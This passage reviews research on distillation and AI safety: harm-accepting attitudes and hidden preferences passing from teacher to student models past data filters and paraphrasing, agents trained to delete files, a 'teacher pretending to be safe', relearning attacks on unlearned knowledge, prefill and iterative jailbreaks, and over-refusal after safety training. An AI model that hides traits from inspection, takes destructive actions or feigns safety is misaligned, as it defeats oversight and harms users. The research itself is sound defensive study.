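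It is unclear whether the original teacher also passed on its attitude. All three of its students moved towards its score of 50.6%, but when Tang and Yen used an unaltered Mistral model as the teacher, two of the three students moved away from that model's score. Learning to reason at greater length may itself have changed the students' choices.

The extra harm avoidance came with less pragmatism. When only property was at risk, Qwen went ahead in 95.3% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 85.4% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 92.7% and 81.7%. Some of the shift is therefore general caution, though these differences are less than half as large as those for harm to people. *ManagerBench* reports a similar trade-off in leading models from 2025, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harm but were much less pragmatic as a result.

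In the delivery scenario, Granite students of both teachers listed much the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher then concluded that the risk was acceptable because other companies were already taking it, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher concluded that even a 5% chance of injury was a serious ethical concern.

Tang and Yen also gradually changed the harm-avoiding teacher's student into the harm-accepting teacher's student by adding a growing fraction of the difference between the two students' parameters. The student's readiness to accept harm rose as the fraction grew, while a random change of the same size had no comparable effect.

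### Where the effect was weak

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. These teachers were 26.8 points apart in harm avoidance, nearly as far as the Qwen teachers, but the gap between their students was only 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Transfer was weaker to Ministral than to Qwen2.5-7B, even though Ministral comes from the same company as these teachers. The cause of the weaker transfer from the Mistral teachers is unknown.

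The students of the two kinds of teacher also showed no consistent difference in how often they refused harmful requests. This doesn't contradict König and colleagues, because they deliberately weakened their teachers' refusals, while Tang and Yen's teachers refused about as often as the original models. A developer who tests only refusals could therefore miss a change in how a model weighs harm against business goals.

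In PropensityBench, another test, an agent can use a forbidden tool when the permitted method keeps failing. When the forbidden tool had an openly harmful name, Granite students that used any tool chose the forbidden one in 74.7% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher, and in 68.1% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Qwen2.5-7B students, the figures were 30.6% and 25.5%. These differences are small, and the one for Granite depends on counting unfinished scenarios as safe.

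The training method may also matter. Tang and Yen trained their students with LoRA rather than full fine-tuning, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that lower-rank corrections transmit hidden preferences more strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Earlier work had found that transmission peaked at intermediate ranks, which they attribute to the use of one learning rate for every rank. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly. Imprinting might therefore be weaker in a fully fine-tuned student, at least with only a few thousand answers.

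### A teacher that only grades

A further experiment used on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite wrote their own answers to the same 6,943 questions, and a Qwen3-32B teacher only scored them. Granite and the teacher split text into tokens differently, so Tang and Yen compared the two models' probabilities over the shortest stretches of text where their token boundaries lined up. An early version of the loss accidentally rewarded short answers, and the average answer shrank from 449 tokens to six before Tang and Yen corrected it.

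Averaged over three seeds, Qwen's harm avoidance was 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one, while Granite's was 33.4% and 42.5%. The difference was significant in all six pairs of runs. For Qwen, it came almost entirely from the harm-accepting teacher, because the harm-avoiding teacher had about the same effect as the original model.

These gaps are less than half as large as those from teacher-written answers, but the learning rate was also ten times lower, so the smaller effect is not evidence that on-policy distillation is safer. On-policy distillation also taught Granite science poorly. In all nine runs, Granite's accuracy on unseen questions ended below its starting level, although some of its longer answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion.

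Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared on-policy distillation with other methods more fairly by tuning the learning rate for each. Their teachers and students shared a base model. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on harmful responses to one kind of request, such as medical advice, which made it behave badly on other subjects too. The student then learned from the teacher on harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of coherent but harmful or untruthful responses from Llama-3.1-8B students. The percentage was 83.3% for their teachers and 6.7% for the original model.

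| Training method | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Teacher's text and full probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |

On everyday prompts, on-policy distillation transmitted more of the bad behaviour than training on the teacher's text did. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, removing the student's misaligned answers before each update made no difference, so the teacher was not just reinforcing occasional bad answers.

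Mathematics problems passed on much less of the teacher's behaviour, although there were more than six times as many of them. A worked solution leaves little room for a teacher's character to affect the wording. Tang and Yen's science questions may have the same limitation. If so, a teacher's answers to open-ended questions could influence its students' behaviour more strongly.

### Removing the signal from the answers

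Schrodi and colleagues found that leaving divergence tokens out of the loss mostly prevented a preference from passing through number lists. Tang and Yen tried the same remedy, identifying divergence tokens by comparing each teacher with its opposite. Only about 2% of positions were divergence tokens. None of the 40 most common ones for either teacher referred to harm or safety. The word "how", for example, was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.

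The next table shows the gap in harm avoidance, in percentage points, between students of the two teachers. As a control, Tang and Yen also left out an equal number of randomly chosen positions.

| Positions left out | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the gap by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite, with no significant loss of accuracy on science questions. The Granite result is more convincing. Qwen's gap was still 19.6 points, and one of the ordinary runs with a different seed had a gap of only 18.7 points, so chance could account for much of Qwen's reduction.

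Some of the effect survives, which is unsurprising because the definition of a divergence token depends only on each teacher's top choice. Teachers with the same top choice can still assign it different probabilities, and those differences affect which words appear over thousands of sampled answers.

Paraphrasing the answers did not remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had each of the three original student models paraphrase the teachers' answers before training. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained significantly more harm-avoiding, but the size of the gap varied. For Granite students, it was 22.2 points when Qwen rewrote the answers, 14.7 when Ministral did and 7.3 when Granite did.

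The rewriting kept most of the original wording. When Qwen rewrote the text, over 90% of the words at divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the new version, and about two-thirds were still divergence tokens there. More thorough rewriting might have removed more of the signal.

The model that rewrites the answers can also influence the student. Qwen students trained on answers rewritten by Ministral scored 10 to 27 points lower on harm avoidance than before distillation, whichever teacher had written the original answers. Ministral had the lowest harm avoidance of the three student models, so its rewriting may have passed on this tendency. But Granite also had lower harm avoidance than Qwen, and its rewriting raised Qwen's harm avoidance for two of the three teachers.

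In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) showed more directly that a paraphraser can transmit a trait. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, was trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. The student named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 points more often than a student of a neutral paraphraser when its teacher had been told to love dolphins, and eagles 11.1 points more often when its teacher had been told to love eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the effect for owls was not significant.

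A dolphin-loving teacher raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points even when it faithfully paraphrased claims that dolphins are vicious or ugly. Paraphrases of the same claims by a neutral teacher did not lower the student's preference, so the insults apparently did little to counter the dolphin-loving teacher's influence.

Blank and colleagues reproduced transfer through paraphrases in Llama-3.1-8B, using a preference for tigers as the trait, and again found that a single steering vector carried it. Both studies used the same model as teacher and student, so they show that faithful paraphrases can transmit a trait, but they don't test whether this happens between model families.

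### Safety training after distillation

A developer who finds the problem only after distillation can train the student further. Tang and Yen tried three methods on students of the original and harm-accepting Qwen3 teachers. The first was supervised training on 5,000 safe responses. The other two used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. One used pairs about safety in general, and the other used pairs that closely resembled ManagerBench scenarios. The table gives harm avoidance in per cent.

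| Student and its teacher | No further training | Supervised | General preferences | Targeted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.6 | 3.1 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting | 31.0 | 3.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Granite, original | 44.7 | 7.6 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Granite, harm-accepting | 28.1 | 4.1 | 65.5 | 55.0 |

Supervised training almost eliminated the students' harm avoidance, raised the share of harmful HarmBench requests they answered to at least 60%, and cut their accuracy on science questions by 13 to 27 points. The learning rate was 20 times higher than for preference training, so the students may have changed too much. The comparison does not show that supervised training would fail with gentler settings.

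Preference training raised harm avoidance in every case, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still scored lower than students of the original teacher. For Qwen, training on general preferences narrowed the gap only from 14.6 to 12.8 points. For Granite, the gap fell from 16.6 to 7.0 points, and the student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm much more than the original teacher's student did without preference training. By that standard the repair worked, but the student's pragmatism fell from 92.7% to 75.4%.

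Changing the training answers had fewer side effects. Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original model's answers to the same questions. With half replaced, Qwen's harm avoidance was 47.4%, not significantly different from that of a student trained entirely on the original model's answers. For Granite, this required replacing three-quarters of the answers, which brought harm avoidance to 46.5%. Pragmatism stayed near 90% and accuracy did not change significantly. To use this method, the developer has to know which teacher is at fault and have a better one available.

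### Filtered data and other model families

The evidence on whether hidden traits can pass between model families is mixed. In work by Dubiński and colleagues, a Nemotron student did not learn letter counting from its Qwen teacher. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for trees and colours passed through number lists between small Pythia and OLMo models, which differ in architecture and starting parameters. The effect was significant when results for six preferences were combined. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. A shared base model therefore makes transfer much stronger but may not be necessary.

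Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model favour a subject such as the United Kingdom and had it answer everyday instructions. They removed answers that mentioned or hinted at the subject, yet students from several other families still came to favour it. Further filtering made little difference, even when they specified exactly what the filter should look for. Having another model paraphrase the answers usually weakened the effect but did not reliably stop it.

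Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from similar pretraining text, so they all connect the same turns of phrase with the same subject. Their strictest filter caught one answer that used the British phrase "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". The preference also transferred better with open-ended prompts, which give a teacher more freedom in its wording.

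Feng and colleagues say that later investigations support this explanation, finding that people and AI judges can often identify the preference by reading the data. Phantom transfer would then be a subtle kind of learning from content, unlike subliminal learning through numbers, and better inspection could catch it. Imprinting may work the same way, since it crosses between model families and so cannot depend entirely on accidental connections inside one model. It is not known whether a careful reader could tell the harm-accepting teacher's science answers from the harm-avoiding teacher's.

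Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, looked for the same kind of transfer in agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as writing reports. They discarded every plan that contained a word or tool related to deletion and trained students on the rest. They then tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the agent could delete something or choose a milder action.

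A student with the same base model as its teacher chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% before training. A control student, whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks, reached 16.4%, so part of the increase did not depend on the first teacher's bias toward deletion. The teachers' short plans apparently taught students to act at once instead of investigating. When agents could investigate first and their actions had real effects in a simulated system, the control student's rate fell to 5.1%, while the student of the deletion-biased teacher still chose a destructive action first in 24.9% of trials.

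The evidence for transfer between families is weak, although Tang and Yen cite this work as a demonstration of it. A Qwen2.5-7B student of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials on average, compared with 16.2% before training, but one of its three training runs scored only 3.6%. Because no Qwen student was trained on a harmless teacher, the 9-point rise could come entirely from learning to act immediately. Results also varied within the Llama family, from 8.8% to 59.8% across three runs.

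Dang and colleagues also had another language model check the filtered plans for any hint of deletion. It removed only one of the 1,200 plans, and the transfer did not decrease. They suggest that the filtering itself might carry information. The filter had discarded between 39% and 84% of this teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the selection of remaining tasks could reflect the teacher's habit even if every remaining plan was harmless. However, larger Qwen models also acquired the habit when the filter kept most of the data, so transfer does not require heavy filtering.

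Instructions could override the acquired habit. When a task explicitly forbade deletion, students chose it in 0% to 3% of trials in nearly all configurations, although one reached 14.1%.

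## Distilling from a corrected teacher

A student can pick up its teacher's attitudes along with its skills, so a developer may want to correct the teacher before distilling it. The correction can be as simple as an instruction in the teacher's prompt, or it can be further training that keeps some dangerous knowledge out of the teacher's outputs. Distillation may improve on this kind of training, because a student with new parameters does not inherit the knowledge that remains in the teacher's parameters.

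### Context distillation

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) gave language models a prompt of fourteen conversations with an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. The models then tended to behave like that assistant. But a long prompt takes computation to process and uses up part of the limited text a model can read at once.

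Fine-tuning on the fourteen conversations would remove the need for the prompt, but it has a different effect from prompting. For example, a language model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts that 64 comes next. Fine-tuning a model on the same list teaches it to predict lists of that kind, but not to begin its next text with 64.

Context distillation keeps the effect of the prompt. The teacher is the original model with the prompt, and the student is a copy that learns to give the same probabilities without it:

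$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ is the prompt, $p_\theta$ is the student and $X$ is text from a large general collection.

Suppose the prompt shows an assistant that admits ignorance, and the text contains a question about who won a village chess cup in 1962. Without the prompt, the model begins its answer with an invented name with a probability of 0.7, with "I" (as in "I don't know") with 0.1, and with something else with 0.2. With the prompt, these become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The student starts out identical to the unprompted model, so its loss on this token is

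$$0.2\,\log\frac{0.2}{0.7} + 0.6\,\log\frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 0.82$$

The gradients for the three logits are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, so training makes the invented name less likely and "I" more likely. Wherever the prompt doesn't affect the next token, the loss starts at zero and the student has nothing to learn.

Askell and colleagues found that in larger models, context distillation reduced toxic text about as much as the prompt did. Both slightly lowered accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. People who chatted with the models preferred the prompted version to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's benefit.

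*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) points out that in the owl experiments, too, the researchers removed the teacher's prompt before training the student. A developer who distils a safety prompt may therefore pass on side effects of its wording along with the intended behaviour.

### Safety instructions for the teacher

Safety training often makes reasoning models worse at reasoning, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this loss to training on text the model would not have written. Among existing methods, SafeChain fine-tunes on 40,000 safe reasoning texts from a larger model, and STAR-1 uses 1,000 texts written with reference to safety policies.

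ThinkSafe uses no outside teacher. The model writes its own answers under an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a safety classifier discards the unsafe answers. The model then trains on the remaining answers without the instruction. This is context distillation using the instructed model's text instead of its probabilities.

Fu and colleagues replaced the fixed answers with on-policy self-distillation, in a method they call OPSA. The student answers a request $x$ with no instruction. A frozen copy of the original model, which does have an instruction $c_x$, scores every token of the student's answer $y$:

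$$L(\theta) = \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid c_x,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The instruction tells the teacher to refuse harmful requests and help with others. In practice, the student was trained on an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses a written safety policy as the teacher's instruction and reverse KL alone, on the grounds that a safe student need not cover every acceptable answer but should give little probability to answers that break the policy.

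The instruction has the most effect on roughly the first ten tokens, where an opening such as "Sure" or "Here" commits the model to complying. OPSA concentrates its corrections on these tokens because teacher and student mostly agree on the later ones. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of the answer the same weight.

A student can learn little from an instruction that barely changes the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues therefore measured a "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests for which an instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. If a model answers 80 of 100 harmful requests unsafely and the instruction makes 50 of those answers safe, the rate is 50%. They generated 30 instructions and chose the one with the highest rate. In a separate check on three models, they trained students with three instructions whose rates ranged from 9% to 78%, and instructions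 with higher rates always produced safer students.

The table gives averages, in per cent, over five models. Three are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and two are models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

| Safety training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Reasoning and coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
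| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

OPSA removed about three-quarters of the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by less than half a point, though the smallest Qwen model lost 3.7 points and the largest gained 2.5. The main drawback was that all five models refused more harmless requests than before. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B went from refusing none of them to refusing 20.8%.

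OPSA also made the models harder to attack. Models trained with it resisted better than those trained with ThinkSafe, at every size, when the attacker wrote the first words of the model's answer, and no such attack succeeded against the two larger Qwen models. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models when another model kept revising the request, trying to find a version that worked. For Qwen3-0.6B, these attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for ThinkSafe and 49.5% before any safety training.

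Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to training on the student's own text. But OPSA also gave the student the teacher's full probabilities and picked its instruction by search, and either could account for part of that advantage.

*EOPSA* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in this kind of training. Once the student's answer goes wrong, the teacher's guidance on later tokens becomes unreliable. The instruction also changes the teacher's style, so part of the loss penalizes differences in wording that have nothing to do with safety. *When Context Returns* (2026) adds a test that developers could easily forget, evaluating the student with the original prompt restored as well as without it.

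### Knowledge that unlearning only hides

Researchers can also prompt a teacher to withhold knowledge. In *DUET* (2026), they prompted the teacher to forget the Harry Potter books, and the student learned to do so without the prompt. They then told both models to ignore any previous instructions. On 500 questions about the series, this badly weakened the prompted teacher's forgetting, but the distilled student still showed little knowledge of the books.

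Unlearning methods fine-tune a model to do badly on a "forget set", such as texts about biological weapons, while preserving its performance on a "retain set". In a relearning attack, an attacker who has the model's parameters fine-tunes it again to bring the knowledge back, which often happens quickly. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), fine-tuning on only 400 ordinary examples raised the success rate of attacks on an unlearned model to about 40%.

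Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that better unlearning of the same kind would not solve this. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English only. They then distilled the oracle into the bilingual model until the two gave nearly identical outputs in both languages. They also distilled it into a new network with random parameters.

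All three models now behaved as if they had never learned Korean. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the new network and the oracle, which relearned at about the same speed. The same thing happened with 300-million-parameter models that had learned arithmetic and were meant to forget multiplication and division.

For example, suppose a simplified network's early layers multiply two numbers, and a single weight passes the product to the output. Setting that weight to zero hides the skill completely. The outputs then match the oracle's on every input, so the distillation loss is zero and training doesn't change the early layers. An attacker can recover the skill by restoring that one weight. Nothing in the same outputs would lead a new network trained on them to develop the multiplying layers, so the attacker would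 have to teach it multiplication from the beginning.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

A developer who needs unlearning has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. They tried three ways to suppress the teacher's knowledge. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Maximum entropy trains the model to give every token the same probability on the forget set. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random direction.

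Maximum entropy appeared to work well. The teacher's loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss from guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

They then distilled each suppressed teacher into a new, randomly initialized network of the same design, using forward KL on the original pretraining text, including the Korean. Distillation needs no labels marking forbidden text, though the unlearning step needed them for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

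The relearning attack lasted up to 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean in the language experiment. Lee and colleagues repeated it at ten learning rates and, at each point, reported the result most favourable to the attacker. The distilled student relearned more slowly than its teacher with all three unlearning methods and on both tasks. In some cases, it was nearly as slow as a model trained from scratch on data with all the forbidden material removed.

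The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems but only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the maximum-entropy teacher. Distillation can pass on knowledge that still shows in the teacher's outputs, so how much the student learns of it depends on how thoroughly the first step suppressed it in the teacher.

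### Damaging the student instead of replacing it

Training a new network costs about as much as the original pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the suppressed teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much damage to do, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With both at 1, the student is a new random network. Distillation then repairs the student until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has passed once over the pretraining data.

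More damage made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. To compare settings, Lee and colleagues placed each student's performance $P$ after the attack on a scale from the suppressed teacher to the model trained on filtered data:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{teacher}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{teacher}}}$$

If an attack restored multiplication to 80% accuracy in the teacher, 40% in the filtered model and 50% in the student, the student's robustness would be 0.75. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation used, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, meaningful gains required an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55.

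At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train that model. This excludes the computation used to train the original model, so filtering would take less computation overall for a developer who has not yet started training and can identify the forbidden data. UNDO is more useful when a developer finds unwanted knowledge in a finished model, or was going to distil the model anyway.

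The test closest to practical use gave weaker results. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tried to remove knowledge measured by WMDP, a set of biology and cybersecurity questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, the students resisted relearning better than their teachers under seven kinds of attack. But their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off between general knowledge and resistance to attack.

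The available computation was not enough to repair heavier damage. At $\alpha = 0.35$, MMLU accuracy after distillation was 37%, and at 0.6 it was 25%, the same as guessing among four answers. The repair used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the tokens Google had used to train the model. In the small experiments, repair at $\alpha = 0.6$ had required about 35% of the pretraining text for language and 20% for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues expect that a large developer would have enough computation for this, but they have not shown that UNDO works as well on a model of practical size.

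*Exclusive Unlearning* reports a similar problem with new networks. A randomly initialised model trained only on data for the skills to be kept scored close to 0%, because that data was not enough to teach it language.

### Filtered data as the standard

Other research supports the claim that ordinary unlearning mostly hides knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model unlearned with RMU recovered the forbidden knowledge within 50 steps of fine-tuning, while a model trained on strictly filtered data took 350. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that this gap grows with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much data to defeat the best form of filtering as to defeat RMU.

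But matching a filtered model may not be enough. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on web text after removing the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Applying RMU to it after pretraining raised the number to about 150,000.

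They then tried suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model took one step that raised its loss on some of the removed documents. An attacker now needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the model's loss on general text hardly changed. The advantage over filtering grew with model size.

Glarou and Jaggi did not test UNDO, and they measured relearning differently from Lee and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Their results suggest that a student can match a model trained on filtered documents and still be easy to retrain. Actively suppressing the knowledge while the student learns everything else might protect the student better against relearning it.

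In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee doubts that any robust unlearning method needs little compute. Each of a network's parameters supports many abilities, so removing one ability means rebuilding much of the network. Lee considers damaging the network necessary but not sufficient, because a developer still has to restore the wanted abilities and check that the unwanted one does not return.

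### Hidden traits and the student's starting point

In subliminal learning, a student trained on a teacher's number lists can pick up the teacher's preference for owls. This seems to contradict the account above, since a suppressed teacher's harmless outputs might pass on its hidden knowledge in the same way. Lee argues that such transfer requires the teacher and student to share an initialization, which a new, randomly initialized student does not.

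The evidence for this is strong when the student trains only on text. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Pythia students were trained on number lists from a teacher with the same base model, and 97% of them named the teacher's animal with higher probability than any control student did. The median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the base models had different starting parameters and a different order of pretraining data, only 19% of students passed this test, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

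When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, however, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Much of the preference passed through the small probabilities that the teacher gave to animal names, even though the text contained none. Unlearning followed by distillation also uses probabilities, so a new student can learn any tendency visible in them. It should not inherit structure in the teacher's parameters that has no effect on those probabilities.

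The students in these experiments had already been pretrained, unlike a randomly initialized student. The closest comparison is with students taken from very early in pretraining. Those taken after 2,000 of 143,000 steps acquired almost nothing from a fully pretrained teacher's probabilities, but those taken after 4,000 steps could acquire its preference. A randomly initialized student would probably reach that stage early in a full distillation run, so starting from scratch may protect it from the teacher's preference only briefly.

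UNDO carries a further risk because its student starts from the teacher's parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small gradient step on a teacher's outputs cannot, to a first approximation, move a nearby student away from that teacher. If the student differs from the teacher only by the damage done to it, training it on the teacher's outputs tends to reverse that damage, which could rebuild hidden structure along with the wanted abilities. The theorem covers only small differences, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that starting students from their teachers' parameters is a common way to improve distillation.

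UNDO's student also starts out less random than the method's name suggests. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each student parameter is 0.4 times the teacher's value plus 0.06 times a random value. If the random values are about as large as the teacher's parameters, the cosine similarity between student and teacher is 0.99. With $\beta = 0$, as in the Gemma experiment, the student is a scaled-down copy of the teacher, and the similarity is exactly 1. In the image experiments of Stanton and colleagues, a student that began with 37.5% of its teacher's parameters returned to almost complete agreement with the teacher.

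Nevertheless, UNDO students relearned more slowly, so repair did not fully restore the hidden knowledge. Whether it restores other traits is unknown. Noise strengthened transfer in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, but there the teacher and student had the same noise, whereas in UNDO only the student has it.

No study seems to have measured both relearning and trait transfer in the same students. Lee and colleagues measured only relearning, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* measured only preferences. An experiment could measure both by giving a teacher an unrelated preference, suppressing its Korean, and distilling it into students with different amounts of damage. If the students still had the preference at levels of damage that kept them from relearning Korean quickly, UNDO would be better suited to removing knowledge than dispositions.

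### What the teacher has to get right

Context distillation and unlearning followed by distillation both require a teacher whose outputs on the distillation data already show the desired behaviour. For OPSA, the teacher flip rate tests part of this before training begins. For unlearning, the teacher must fail at the forbidden subject in ordinary text as well as when asked about it directly. Suppose the forbidden skill is multiplication, and a story mentions six boxes of eight eggs. If the teacher gives "48" a high probability as the total, the student is trained to multiply by text that nobody would have thought to remove.

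Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a related plan for a model that has picked up bad tendencies during reinforcement learning. The developer would distil the model's abilities back into the original base model, choosing outputs that teach the abilities without the tendencies. This works best if the base model is not misaligned. But teacher and student would then share a base model, and hidden traits pass through text most easily between models that do.

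Lee proposes distilling even a model that only pretends to be safe into a new network, arguing that the student would learn the pretence and not what it hides. This is speculation, and the imprinting experiments give a reason for caution. Tang and Yen's student models had different base models from their teacher and were trained only on its correct answers to science questions, yet they picked up its readiness to accept harm. For Lee's proposal to work, the teacher's pretence would have to extend to its choice of individual words.
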